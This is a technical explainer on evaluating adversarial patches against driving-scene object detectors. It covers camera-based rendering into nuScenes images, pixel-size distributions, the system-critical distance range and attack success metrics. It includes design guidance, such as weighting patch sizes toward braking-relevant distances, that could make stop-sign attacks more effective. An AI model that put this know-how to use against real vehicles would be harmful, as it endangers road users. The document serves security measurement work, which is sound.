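# Placing adversarial objects in real driving scenes: camera-based rendering, manual annotation and the gap to physical tests

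## What placing an adversarial object in a driving scene is meant to measure

An adversarial object is a physical thing, flat or three-dimensional, whose appearance or shape is designed to mislead a computer vision model. The best-known kind is the adversarial patch, a printed or printable pattern that makes a model miss or misread what is in front of the camera. Self-driving cars and cars with driver assistance use such models to find traffic signs, pedestrians and other vehicles, so security researchers have for years designed patches for road scenes and tested how well they work. In much of this testing, the researcher uses a computer to draw the object into recorded driving images and runs the model on the result. Setting the object's position and size in the image, and determining whether the result resembles what a real camera would have recorded, is a measurement problem separate from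 designing the attack.

Placing an adversarial object in a driving scene is meant to measure how often the object fools a car's vision model, and under what conditions. For a printed patch stuck on a stop sign, a useful result is a curve of miss rate against distance as the car approaches, for a given camera, model and road. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses the term "operational envelope" for the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds, and argues that a patch that works from one carefully chosen view may pose little practical risk.

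### Why researchers rarely just drive past the sign

The obvious way to draw that curve is to print the pattern, put up the sign and drive. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this with commercial cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they describe as the first large-scale measurement of its kind. They borrowed or rented four car models and drove them towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons, from about 50 metres away and at 5 mph, the most that the car park allowed. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28.

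An attack that works half the time would still succeed in all three runs of one series in eight, so three successes out of three do not show that an attack works reliably. The team estimated that proper statistics might take more than 30 runs per combination, which was more than they could carry out, and noted that earlier studies of commercial cars had made a single run per attack. The runs also could not provide the distances, because a production car does not generally show its driver what the model detects in each frame. With speed-limit signs, the dashboard changed only when the car was halfway past the sign.

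Photographing a printed patch without a test car costs less, but Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) describe similar problems with it in *REAP*, a benchmark of patches on road signs. The work is slow, so samples are small, and research groups use different angles, distances, lighting and even printers, so nobody can compare results across papers. Tests on public roads also raise safety concerns because they try to prevent a moving car from detecting a stop sign.

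### Why a random position answers a different question

Digital testing avoids the cost of physical tests, and its simplest form is to paste the pattern somewhere in a photograph. This was a reasonable way to start. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, 2017) describes patches meant to work in any scene and anywhere in the field of view, against image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Placing a patch at random positions is a fair test of whether it works anywhere.

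A stop sign, by contrast, stands at the roadside at a fixed height, so its position and size in the picture depend on where the car is. Random pasting ignores this relationship. It can put a patch in the sky or make one as large as a bus, so the resulting average includes many pictures that no drive would produce. Hingun and colleagues count random placement among the most common digital methods and object that it disregards the physical constraints. Yuan and Zhang add that a flat overlay can keep facing the camera squarely where the real patch would be slanted, partly out of view or too small to matter.

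Hingun and colleagues tested a 10-by-10-inch adversarial patch against Faster R-CNN, a widely used detection model. The patch succeeded 73.1% of the time on synthetic signs placed at random in background photographs, and 39.2% of the time on real signs in street photographs, where it was drawn to match each sign's angle and lighting. The two tests also differed in lighting and in the signs themselves, so placement does not account for the whole gap.

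### What counts as a success

The models in question are object detectors, which take an image and return a list of boxes, each with a label such as "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The evaluator sets a confidence threshold and discards every box that scores below it. If a patch lowers a sign's score from 0.9 to 0.45, the sign counts as missed at a threshold of 0.5 but detected at 0.4. A second threshold sets how much the detector's box must overlap the sign's true outline to count as a hit. Success rates from papers that use different thresholds are therefore not directly comparable.

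The usual summary is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images in which the attack has its intended effect. This rate depends on which images are counted. In an invented example, a detector is tested on 100 photographs of a stop sign taken from various distances. Without a patch, it finds the sign in 60 and misses it in 40, mostly because the sign is too far away. With the patch, it finds the sign in 30, all of them among the original 60. An evaluator who counts every miss reports an ASR of 70%. One who counts only the 60 images in which the detector found the sign without the patch reports 50%, because 30 of those detections were lost. Under the first method, a blank sticker with no effect on the detector would have an ASR of 40%.

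Hingun and colleagues use the stricter count. Their ASR is the number of signs detected without the patch but missed (or misread) with it, divided by the number detected without it. In the street-photograph test above, Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of patched signs, but it had already missed 20.2% of clean ones, so the ASR was 39.2%. This formula needs the same picture with and without the patch. Digital insertion easily produces such pairs, whereas two drives past a sign never give quite the same frames.

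Some published results use the looser count. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed printed stop signs at the roadside for *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, the paper that introduced the SysAdv attack design. They placed the camera along the car's direction of travel, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They split the approach into nine stretches and ran detectors on at least 400 frames from each. For RP2, an older attack, they reported an overall attack success rate (ASR) of 71.2% against the YOLOv2 detector.

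| Distance | Clean sign detected | Patched sign detected | ASR as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% | 23.8% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% | 65.4% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 25–45 m (four stretches) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 71.2% is the plain mean of the nine stretches, and in five of them the detector never found the clean sign either. Without those five, the mean drops to about 35%. Even that overstates the patch's effect, because the patch lowered detection only within 10 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. Filming from further away would have raised the overall figure without any change to the patch.

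### Two ways to put the object in its place

Placement matters both when an attacker designs a patch and when someone tests it. A pattern tuned to a single photograph tends to fail once the angle or distance changes. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced. At each step of the design, the computer samples random changes of size, angle or lighting and adjusts the pattern to work on average over all of them.

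For patches on road objects, Wang and colleagues wrote this average down in the SysAdv paper in a form that shows where placement comes in. Slightly simplified, the designer looks for the patch *p* that minimises

E<sub>s∼S</sub> [ L( M(*p*, O, *s*, B) ) ]

Here M applies the patch to the object O, resizes the object to *s* pixels and places it in a background image B. L is a loss that falls as the attack gets more effective, and E is the average over sizes drawn from a distribution S. How realistic the placement is depends only on S and M. If S contains sizes that a car's camera seldom records, or M puts the sign where no sign could stand, the patch is tuned for unrealistic images.

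The SysAdv paper names two methods for filling in S and M from actual distances on the road. In camera-based rendering, the evaluator uses the object's 3D position and the camera's calibration to compute the object's location and size in the image. The calibration consists of the camera's known focal length and image centre (intrinsics) and its position and orientation on the vehicle (extrinsics). In manual annotation, a person marks where the object belongs in the image, usually by its corner points.

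Wang and colleagues used both camera-based rendering and manual annotation. For stop signs, they projected the four corners of a sign into images from the driving dataset nuScenes and measured the distances between them in pixels. For an adversarial T-shirt, meant to hide a pedestrian, they filmed their own videos and marked four corner points for the patch by hand. This choice makes practical sense because a sign is rigid and has standard dimensions, while a shirt moves and creases with its wearer and its position isn't in any calibration file.

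### What nuScenes gives an evaluator

nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes, each 20 seconds long, which the self-driving company nuTonomy recorded in Boston and Singapore. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, describe cars with six cameras covering the full circle, plus radar and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Each camera takes 12 pictures a second, and the published images are 1600 by 900 pixels.

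Human annotators labelled only two moments per second, which the dataset calls keyframes. At 25 mph, a car travels about 5.6 metres between keyframes and a little under one metre between camera frames. An evaluator who wants a smooth approach to a sign also has to use the camera frames between keyframes.

The nuScenes camera sensor records 1600 by 1200 pixels, but the dataset's team cut off the top 300 rows as generally irrelevant to driving, according to *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective by members of that team. A sign mounted higher than the camera moves up the image as the car approaches, so the crop makes it leave the frame earlier.

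For camera-based rendering, the dataset's most useful feature is its calibration records. Caesar and colleagues measured every sensor's position relative to the midpoint of the rear axle, used a patterned board to find each camera's intrinsics and lens distortion, and updated these values about twice a week over six months of recording. According to Fong and colleagues, the team then projected lidar points onto the images from each drive to check whether the outlines of stationary objects lined up, and corrected the parameters by eye where they were systematically off. The dataset also gives the car's own position to within 10 centimetres. An evaluator can therefore place an imaginary sign at a fixed position in the world and compute where it appears in every frame.

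The evaluator cannot look up where the real stop signs are. The annotators drew a 3D box around each labelled object, with its position, dimensions and heading, provided that at least one lidar or radar point fell on it. But the 23 classes that Caesar and colleagues list cover vehicles, pedestrians, animals and movable objects such as traffic cones and barriers, not traffic signs. The dataset's map has layers for traffic lights and stop lines, and a later extension, OpenLane-V2, added manual annotations of road signs, but these do not establish the signs' 3D positions. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that even the map's traffic-light positions are not accurate enough, and its method starts from OpenLane-V2's 2D image boxes instead.

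A stop sign placed in nuScenes by calculation normally stands where the evaluator chose to put it. This is fine for measuring how many pixels a sign fills at 20 metres. It supports claims about whole images less well, because the frame has no real sign nearby from which to judge how bright the added sign should be or what should stand in front of it.

### The kinds of evidence

Studies of the opening question use different kinds of evidence. Calculation takes the least effort, and gives the size and position of a sign at each distance without running a detector. Inserting the object into real camera frames adds a detector and tests it on images where the street, light and camera noise are real and only the object is artificial.

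Other researchers render the entire scene, either in a driving simulator or in a reconstruction of a real place. This lets them choose any viewpoint, but the patch may still be poorly placed. According to *ALLUDE* (2026), which presents a system for such tests, researchers often render a plain coloured panel in the simulator and paste the patch over it afterwards, and an error of a couple of pixels can then make the patch look drastically different from one frame to the next. *MotionPatch* (2026) reconstructs scenes from driving logs and renders patches on human figures inside them.

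Tests that place printed objects in front of real cameras capture the effects of ink, sunlight and the lens, but cover few conditions. Yuan and Zhang's ratings of the options favour the reconstructed scenes they propose, but their criticisms of the alternatives are fair. Real photographs allow little control over the view, image overlays poorly predict how the physical patch behaves, and simulators have little connection to any particular real street.

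Whole-vehicle tests measure what the car does. The car's software may keep acting on a sign it detected a moment earlier, so the car can still stop even if the detector misses the sign in many frames.

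## From distance on the road to size in pixels

A stop sign has a standard width and a car's camera has a fixed lens, so the sign's distance determines how many pixels it fills. In SysAdv, Wang and colleagues used this relationship to choose which sign sizes to design a patch for. They argued that earlier attacks had sampled sizes in proportions that don't occur when a car approaches a real sign, and had included distances too short for the car to stop.

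### The pinhole formula

The pinhole model treats a lens as a single point through which all light passes. Rays from the sign's left and right edges cross at that point and land on the sensor behind it. This makes two triangles of the same shape. One has the sign's width L as its base and the distance D as its height. The other has the width of the image, s, as its base and the focal length f as its height. The ratios of base to height are equal:

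s / f = L / D, so s = fL / D

Here L and D are in metres, and s and f are in pixels. The focal length in pixels, f, is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor. Halving the distance D doubles the size s in the image.

*Tame a Wild Camera* (2023) lists a focal length f of 1,266 pixels for the nuScenes front camera, whose images are 1,600 pixels wide. Without calibration data, an evaluator can estimate f from the horizontal field of view α and the image width N with f = N / (2 tan(α/2)), as *Integrated Design and Reproducible Feasibility Analysis of a Four-Wheel Rover* (2026) does. But Caesar and colleagues state a nominal 70° for this camera, which would give 1,143 pixels and make every sign 10% too small.

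The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets minimum sizes for road signs. According to FHWA's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2023), a stop sign measures 30 inches (0.76 m) across on single-lane roads and 36 inches (0.91 m) on multi-lane roads. An older metric edition, FHWA's *Chapter 2B. Regulatory Signs*, rounds the smaller width to 750 mm. With L = 0.75 m, the formula becomes s = 950 / D.

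| Distance | Width in the 1600-pixel image | Width after shrinking to 416 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 45 m | 21 px | 5.5 px |
| 35 m | 27 px | 7.1 px |
| 20 m | 47 px | 12 px |
| 10 m | 95 px | 25 px |
| 4 m | 237 px | 62 px |

The physical size of the object matters as much as its distance. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes a patch that replaced the face of a stop sign and made a simulated car stop. The same patch worked on a pedestrian's T-shirt only after the researchers enlarged the pedestrian until the patch was as big as a stop sign.

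The table includes the last column because detectors usually shrink the image before processing it. The focal length in pixels shrinks in proportion to the image width, a rule that *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (2026) also uses, so for a 416-pixel input every size is multiplied by 416/1600, or 0.26. This assumes the software keeps the image's proportions. If it squeezes the 1600-by-900 image into a square, the sign at 20 metres is 12 pixels wide and 22 tall.

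A pixel size therefore means little without the resolution of the image it refers to. *TPatch* (2024) reports that attack success against the YOLOv5 detector jumped at patch sizes of 32 and 64 pixels, and links the jumps to the three scales at which YOLOv5 detects objects. A patch covering the whole sign would reach 32 pixels at 30 metres in a full nuScenes image, but only at 7.7 metres in the 416-pixel version.

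### How often each size occurs

A car moving at constant speed records the same number of frames in every metre of road, but the sign's size in pixels changes much faster when the car is close. In images from the nuScenes camera, the sign grows by half a pixel between 45 and 44 metres, and by 47 pixels between 5 and 4 metres. The recording therefore contains many frames at each small size and few at each large size.

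Wang and colleagues derived the exact proportions. Suppose the car starts at distance D<sub>0</sub> and drives at speed v, and the camera records η frames per second. After F frames the car has covered vF/η metres, so D = D<sub>0</sub> − vF/η. Replacing D with fL/s and solving for F gives

F = (η/v) (D<sub>0</sub> − fL/s)

This is the number of frames recorded by the time the sign has grown to s pixels. Its derivative is the number of frames per pixel of size:

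dF/ds = ηfL / (v s²)

To get a probability density over the sizes from s<sub>min</sub> to s<sub>max</sub>, divide by the total number of frames in that range, which is (ηfL/v)(1/s<sub>min</sub> − 1/s<sub>max</sub>):

p(s) = (1/s²) / (1/s<sub>min</sub> − 1/s<sub>max</sub>)

Speed and frame rate cancel out of the share of frames recorded in a given part of the approach. A 12-frame-per-second camera on a car approaching a sign from 45 to 4 metres at 25 mph records about 44 frames, 17 of them in the last 16 metres. At 16 km/h, the average speed of the nuScenes drives, the counts are about 111 and 43, but the share is still 39%. Focal length and sign width also cancel, although they still determine which sizes s<sub>min</sub> and s<sub>max</sub> correspond to a given pair of distances.

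Earlier attacks mostly drew pixel sizes uniformly. For the approach above, a uniform draw between 21 and 237 pixels puts the sign nearer than 20 metres in about 88% of the samples, compared with 39% of the car's frames. Half of the samples show a sign nearer than about 7.3 metres. Few of the samples used to tune a patch therefore cover the distances where the car has to decide whether to brake.

SysAdv checked the 1/s² curve by driving a simulated car towards a stop sign 30 times at 25 mph and plotting how often each size occurred. The histogram had the same general shape as the curve. SysAdv also ran the size-sampling algorithm of a recent attack 30,000 times, which produced a flat histogram. Choosing a size range without reference to a camera remains common. For example, *Vision Transformers* (2025) scales patches to between 25% and 125% of their original size to represent varying distances.

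For use in a program, Wang and colleagues turned the curve into a list of sizes s<sub>1</sub>, …, s<sub>N</sub> with weights

p(s<sub>i</sub>) = (1/s<sub>i</sub>²) / Σ<sub>k</sub> (1/s<sub>k</sub>²)

These weights are right only if the sizes are evenly spaced, say one per pixel. If an evaluator instead computes the sign's size every 5 metres from 5 to 45 metres, the nine sizes already come from equal steps along the road, so each should count for 11%. The formula would give 28% to the sign at 45 metres and 0.4% to the one at 5 metres. Drawing the distance uniformly and computing the size from it avoids this problem, because it produces the 1/s² distribution without weights.

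### The distances at which a miss matters

The density describes how often each size occurs between two limits, which must be chosen separately. Wang and colleagues based them on the car's behaviour and called the result the system-critical range, meaning the distances at which a missed detection can still change what the vehicle does.

The near limit, d<sub>min</sub>, is the minimum braking distance. Once the car is closer than that, even full braking cannot stop it before the line, so detecting the sign makes no difference. Braking distance is v²/(2a), where a is the deceleration. From 35 mph (15.6 m/s), it is about 20 metres at 6.0 m/s², the SysAdv paper's maximum deceleration, and 36 metres at 3.4 m/s², the paper's figure for safe braking. Neither distance includes the software's reaction time, and half a second would add almost 8 metres.

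The far limit, d<sub>max</sub>, depends on detection and tracking. A tracker links detections from frame to frame, starting a track after several detections in a row and deleting it after a set number of consecutive misses. For the car to run the sign, the tracker must have deleted the sign's track by the time the car reaches d<sub>min</sub>. One setting the team tested deletes a track after 40 misses. At 20 frames per second and 35 mph, the car covers 31 metres in that time, so the misses would have to start 51 metres from the sign. The detectors in the study could not detect the sign from that far away, so the team set d<sub>max</sub> at the distance where the detector's detection rate for a clean sign is small. This is a cautious choice. Another tracker setting deletes a track after 6 misses, in which time the car covers less than 5 metres.

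How small the rate should be is a matter of judgement. For YOLOv5 at 35 mph, the paper's example range runs from 20 to 35 metres, although the detector still found the clean sign in about a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 metres. The near limit is also inconsistent in places. The paper's averages for the critical range match its distance-by-distance results only if the range starts at 5 metres, but to stop from 25 mph in that distance, a car would have to brake at 12.5 m/s², about twice the stated maximum.

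Distances from 20 to 35 metres cover a narrow range of pixel sizes. At these distances, the 0.75-metre sign measures 27 to 47 pixels in the full nuScenes image and 7 to 12 pixels in the 416-pixel version. In a steady approach from 45 to 4 metres, 37% of the frames fall in this range, but only 9% of samples do when sizes are sampled uniformly.

By contrast, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) restricts its physical test to close range, on the grounds that success at longer distances is unlikely to cause much danger. In the test, a car drove towards a person holding a printed patch, and the detector missed the person for more than two seconds between 4 metres and contact. The car's average speed over that distance was therefore less than 2 m/s. At that speed it can stop in about a third of a metre, so the last few metres are critical. At 35 mph, a car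 would have to detect the person from much further away to stop in time. Because the critical range depends on speed, a paper that reports one should also state the speed.

### A narrow range of sizes against a wide one

A patch might also work better if it is designed for a narrower range of sizes, because a single pattern then has fewer sizes to cover. Wang and colleagues tested this in simulation with the older RP2 attack on the YOLOv2 detector. They designed one patch for signs between 30 and 100 pixels and another for signs between 30 and 416 pixels, then measured ASR at seven distances.

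| Distance | Designed for 30–100 px | Designed for 30–416 px |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 6.7% | 98.6% |
| 5–10 m | 37.1% | 6.1% |
| 10–15 m | 68.3% | 0% |
| 15–20 m | 81.1% | 1.0% |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 58.5% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 99.1% |
| 30–35 m | 100% | 100% |
| Average | 70.5% | 51.9% |

The averages understate the difference between the patches. They give the single metre between 4 and 5 the same weight as each five-metre stretch, and that metre is the only place where the wide-range patch did better. Weighted by length of road, the figures are about 79% for the narrow-range patch and 46% for the wide-range one. But the high values beyond 20 metres may have little to do with either patch, because the comparison includes no detection rates for a clean sign, and in the roadside filming YOLOv2 never detected a clean sign beyond that distance. The stretches between 10 and 20 metres are the most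 informative. There, the narrow-range patch usually worked and the wide-range one almost never did.

Uniform sampling, rather than the width of the range itself, probably causes part of the wide-range patch's poor performance. Drawing sizes uniformly from 30 to 416 pixels puts only 18% of them below 100 pixels, whereas weighting each size s by 1/s² would put 75% there. The experiment changed only the range, so it cannot separate the two explanations. In the team's later tests with printed signs, which did separate them, the weights alone helped RP2 considerably in the critical range but barely helped the other attack.

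The older *Patch Attack Invariance* (2021) seems to show the opposite. It reports that average patch success rose from 0.31 to 0.67 when training covered distances from 4 to 10 units instead of only 7. But the largest size in that wider range was only 2.5 times the smallest. In the SysAdv comparison, the ratio was 3.3 for the narrow range and almost 14 for the wide one. Some variation in size makes a patch more robust, but too much seems to exceed what a single pattern can handle. The right amount for other attacks and detectors is unknown, since the SysAdv comparison covers one of each.

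It's also unclear how these pixel ranges translate into metres, because the SysAdv paper does not state which image size they refer to. In a full nuScenes image, a sign of 30 to 100 pixels would be 32 to 9.5 metres away, which is a plausible range on the road. In a 416-pixel version of that image, it would be 8 to 2.5 metres away.

A patch designed mainly for small sizes can work less well close up. In *AdROD*, a study of a defence against patches, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) drove a camera towards a stop sign carrying a printed SysAdv patch. ASR was 1.00 between 8 and 4 metres but fell to 0.46 between 4 metres and 1, which they attribute to such close views being rare when the patch was designed. By the braking argument, this drop hardly matters except for a very slow car. At ordinary speeds, a more serious limitation is that the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres, where the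 camera could not capture enough of its pattern.

### Constant speed, a sign that faces the camera and a fixed lens

A car that detects a stop sign slows down, so it records more frames at close range. The simulated car that Wu and colleagues used began braking once its detector had found the sign in three frames within a short time. A car that approaches at 25 mph and brakes at 3.4 m/s² to stop 4 metres from the sign records 58% of its frames within 20 metres of it, compared with 39% at constant speed. The 1/s² curve therefore describes a drive in which the attack succeeds and the car never brakes, which is a reasonable case to design a patch for. An average over recorded drives, in which the cars did stop at signs, should include more large signs than the formula predicts.

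The formula also assumes that the sign is parallel to the image and that D is measured straight ahead along the camera's axis. A sign 4 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side is 5.7 metres away in a straight line, but using 5.7 in the formula gives 168 pixels instead of the correct 237. FHWA recommends mounting signs at right angles to the traffic they serve, so on a straight road a sign is nearly parallel to the image even though it stands to one side. It also recommends turning a sign slightly away from the road where glare makes it hard to read. For a distant sign near the middle of the picture, a 10° turn narrows the image by 1.5% and a 30° turn narrows it by 13%.

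The sideways offset is more of a problem because it can move the sign out of the frame. At 4 metres, the nuScenes front camera's view extends only about 2.5 metres to the right. FHWA recommends at least 12 feet between the edge of the traffic lanes and a sign on a post, with smaller offsets allowed in towns. If the camera is in the middle of a 12-foot lane, a sign 12 feet from the lane's edge starts to leave the frame at about 10 metres and is gone by 9. The sign is at most about 94 pixels wide while fully in view, so the 237 pixels in the table above would never occur. With an offset of 2 feet, the whole sign stays in view until about 5 metres. *AdvScene* describes a related effect in scenes from the Waymo driving dataset. Because a car passes a sign along one side, moving the camera in one direction can turn the sign more edge-on or push it towards the image border. Projecting all four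 corners of the patch, as *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) does in a simulator, accounts for both the angle and the border.

Focal length can safely be assumed fixed for one camera, but not across cars. From the calibration values in *Tame a Wild Camera*, the same sign at 20 metres would measure 27 pixels in the KITTI dataset, 47 in nuScenes, 77 in Waymo and 85 in Cityscapes. Shrinking all four images to 416 pixels across narrows the range to 9–17 pixels, still almost a factor of two. A patch designed for the sign sizes in one dataset may therefore appear at different sizes on another vehicle's camera. Wu and colleagues had this problem when a third party recorded their patches with a wider-angle camera, which made the sign smaller than in their own tests. They designed one patch at an input size of 640 pixels and another at 1280, and the two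 reached similar ASRs of 0.72 and 0.76 against the undefended detector.

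## Placing flat objects with the camera calibration

A sign's distance determines its size in pixels, but drawing it into a recorded image also requires its position in the frame and the shape of its outline. Camera-based rendering calculates all three together. An evaluator chooses where a flat object stands in the world, computes where its four corners fall in the image, and stretches the pattern to fit between them.

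### From a place in the world to four pixels

The calculation uses three coordinate systems. World coordinates are fixed to the ground. Vehicle coordinates move with the car, and their x axis points forward, y left and z up. In camera coordinates, x points right, y down and z in the direction the camera faces.

For each image, the dataset gives the car's position t<sub>v</sub> and rotation R<sub>v</sub> in the world. The calibration gives the camera's position t<sub>c</sub> and rotation R<sub>c</sub> on the car. Each step subtracts a position and undoes a rotation:

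p<sub>vehicle</sub> = R<sub>v</sub><sup>T</sup> (p<sub>world</sub> − t<sub>v</sub>)

p<sub>camera</sub> = R<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup> (p<sub>vehicle</sub> − t<sub>c</sub>)

The superscript T marks the transpose, which for a rotation matrix reverses the rotation. Programs usually write each step as one 4-by-4 matrix and give every point a 1 as its fourth coordinate, so a single multiplication rotates and shifts the point. The code in the *NuScenes Dataset Tutorial* does this to convert the eight corners of an annotated box from world to vehicle to camera coordinates, and then to pixels.

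As an example, take a car 100 metres east and 50 metres north of the map's origin, facing north. Its camera sits 1.7 metres ahead of the rear axle and 1.5 metres above the road, and points straight ahead. The evaluator wants a stop sign 20 metres ahead of the camera and 3 metres to the right, with its centre 2.5 metres above the road. In world coordinates, that centre is at (103, 71.7, 2.5). The two matrices are:

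```
World to vehicle            Vehicle to camera

|  0    1    0   -50 |      |  0   -1    0    0   |
| -1    0    0   100 |      |  0    0   -1    1.5 |
|  0    0    1     0 |      |  1    0    0   -1.7 |
|  0    0    0     1 |      |  0    0    0    1   |
```

The left matrix turns the centre into (21.7, −3, 2.5), and the right matrix turns the result into (3, −1, 20), a point 3 metres right of the camera, 1 metre above it and 20 metres ahead.

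The last matrix holds the intrinsics. With the nuScenes focal length of 1,266 pixels, and assuming that the image centre is exactly in the middle of the 1600-by-900 picture, it is:

```
| 1266      0    800 |
|    0   1266    450 |
|    0      0      1 |
```

Multiplying (3, −1, 20) by this matrix gives (19798, 7734, 20). Dividing the first two numbers by the third gives the pixel position, 989.9 across and 386.7 down. This division makes distant objects appear smaller in the image. It also produces plausible pixel positions for points behind the camera, so the program must reject any point with a negative depth.

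The sign's orientation determines its corners. If **r** is a direction of length 1 along the sign's width and **u** is one along its height, the corners lie at the centre ± 0.375**r** ± 0.375**u** for a sign 0.75 metres across. For a sign that squarely faces the oncoming car, they are:

| Corner | Camera coordinates (m) | Pixel position |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2.625, −1.375, 20 | 966.2, 363.0 |
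| Top right | 3.375, −1.375, 20 | 1013.6, 363.0 |
| Bottom right | 3.375, −0.625, 20 | 1013.6, 410.4 |
| Bottom left | 2.625, −0.625, 20 | 966.2, 410.4 |

The sign is 47 pixels wide, as the size formula predicts. The corners are those of the square around the octagon, and a mask later removes the parts of the square outside the octagon.

### Warping and blending the pattern

A homography is the perspective mapping that carries a flat pattern onto a flat surface seen at an angle. For each pixel (u, v) inside the four projected corners, it gives the matching point (x, y) on the pattern:

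x = (h<sub>1</sub>u + h<sub>2</sub>v + h<sub>3</sub>) / (h<sub>7</sub>u + h<sub>8</sub>v + 1)

y = (h<sub>4</sub>u + h<sub>5</sub>v + h<sub>6</sub>) / (h<sub>7</sub>u + h<sub>8</sub>v + 1)

The mapping has eight unknowns, and each pair of matching corners gives two equations, so four pairs are exactly enough. When the sign faces the camera squarely, h<sub>7</sub> and h<sub>8</sub> are zero and the mapping only scales and shifts the pattern. Turning the sign by 30° makes it narrower, but at 20 metres its near edge is only 2% taller than its far edge.

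The program then looks up a colour for each pixel. If the pattern file is 500 pixels wide and the sign is 47 pixels wide in the image, each image pixel corresponds to about 111 pattern pixels. A real camera pixel averages the light from that whole area. Bilinear interpolation blends only the four nearest pattern pixels, so fine detail can flicker as the sign moves by a fraction of a pixel. Shrinking the pattern before the warp, with each new pixel averaging the area it replaces, prevents this.

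To blend the warped pattern W into the recorded image I, the program computes

I′ = αW + (1 − α)I

for every pixel. The mask α is 1 inside the octagon, 0 outside it and in between for pixels that the edge cuts through.

The mask must also handle occlusion. A van 12 metres ahead should hide a sign at 20 metres, but projection alone draws the sign over the van. The evaluator can set α to zero wherever a real object is nearer than the sign, but this requires the depth of each pixel. Lidar measures depth only at scattered points, and an annotated 3D box covers more of the image than the vehicle inside it. Many evaluators therefore choose locations with nothing in front of the sign, which leaves partly hidden signs out of the results.

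### What a calibration error does

If the recorded direction of the camera is wrong by half a degree sideways, the sign in the example moves by about 11 pixels, nearly a quarter of its width. If the sign's distance is wrong by 1 metre instead, its size changes by about 5%. The table shows the effects of both errors at other distances, along with the effect of a 10-centimetre error in the car's sideways position, the accuracy Caesar and colleagues state for nuScenes. The percentages in the third and fourth columns are shares of the sign's width.

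| Distance | Sign width | Camera direction off by 0.5° | Car's position off by 10 cm | Sign 1 m too far away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 95 px | 12 px (13%) | 13 px (13%) | 9% smaller |
| 20 m | 47 px | 11 px (24%) | 6 px (13%) | 5% smaller |
| 40 m | 24 px | 11 px (47%) | 3 px (13%) | 2% smaller |

Direction errors matter most when the sign is far away, because the shift in pixels stays almost the same while the sign gets smaller in the image. An error in the sign's own orientation matters far less. In the example, turning the sign by half a degree changes its width in the image by only about 0.1%.

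The harm from a shift depends on what the evaluator inserts. If the whole sign is artificial, the patch moves with it, and the sign is the right size but 17 centimetres from the intended spot, which hardly affects a missed-detection rate. If the evaluator adds a patch to a real stop sign in the picture, the same error pushes nearly a quarter of a full-width patch off the sign.

Timing can cause an error of this size even when the calibration is perfect. A car turning at 10° per second rotates half a degree in 50 milliseconds, and at 25 mph it also moves 56 centimetres forward. The evaluator therefore needs the car's pose when the image was taken, not at the time of the nearest lidar scan. A constant error shifts the sign by a similar amount in every frame, but a varying error makes it shake, which could disturb a tracker in a way no real sign would.

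### Projection used only for size

In SysAdv, Wang and colleagues projected a stop sign's corners with the nuScenes tools solely to convert their critical range from metres to pixel sizes. Direction errors nearly cancel here because all four corners shift together, but an error in focal length does not cancel.

The team then designed patches for that range of sizes, printed them and filmed them at the roadside. Using the projected range without the 1/s² weights raised the RP2 attack's ASR within the critical range from 33.1% to 67.1% against YOLOv2, a detector from 2016. Adding the weights raised it to 84.6%. For FTE, a newer attack on the 2020 detector YOLOv5, the figures were 26.6%, 35.9% and 57.4%. These rates count every miss, so they are too high, but the comparison between patches is still informative.

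The evaluation used an iPhone 12 Pro Max, whose focal length may not match the nuScenes camera's, so the gains show that a roughly appropriate range of sizes helps. The evaluation did not test whether a projected sign looks like a filmed one, because the team measured detection rates on the printed signs.

### Patches that follow a vehicle in the image

Two studies from 2023 used the calibration to put patches on real vehicles and other annotated objects in nuScenes. Both attacked 3D detectors, which use images from the car's cameras to estimate an object's heading and its position and dimensions in metres. Their main measure was the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines how many objects the detector finds with how accurately it estimates their properties. NDS runs from 0 to 1 and is also reported as a percentage.

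Xie, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, projected the eight corners and the centre of each object's annotated 3D box into the image. They centred a patch on the projected centre and made its size proportional to the rectangle around the projected points, with scales from 0.1 to 0.4. The patch shrinks correctly as a car drives away, but it always faces the camera. Its physical size is also not fixed, because a car seen from the side fills a wider rectangle than the same car seen from behind, so the patch grows as the car turns side-on.

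The patch also slides over the vehicle as the view changes, whereas a glued poster would stay in place. This happens because the patch is placed at the centre of the 3D box, which lies inside the car. For a 4.5-metre car seen from behind, the centre is about 2.25 metres farther away than the rear surface. If the rear surface is 10 metres ahead and 3 metres to the right, the patch appears 70 pixels from the middle of that surface in a nuScenes image, or about 55 centimetres on the car.

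The patches that Xie and colleagues designed to make detectors misclassify objects lowered scores sharply. The NDS fell from 0.377 to 0.110 for BEVDet (2021), from 0.395 to 0.123 for FCOS3D (2021), and from 0.518 to 0.169 for the larger 2022 version of BEVFormer. The attacked scores are averages over patch scales and come from a small subset of the data, while the clean scores come from the full nuScenes validation set, so the differences do not measure the patches' effect exactly.

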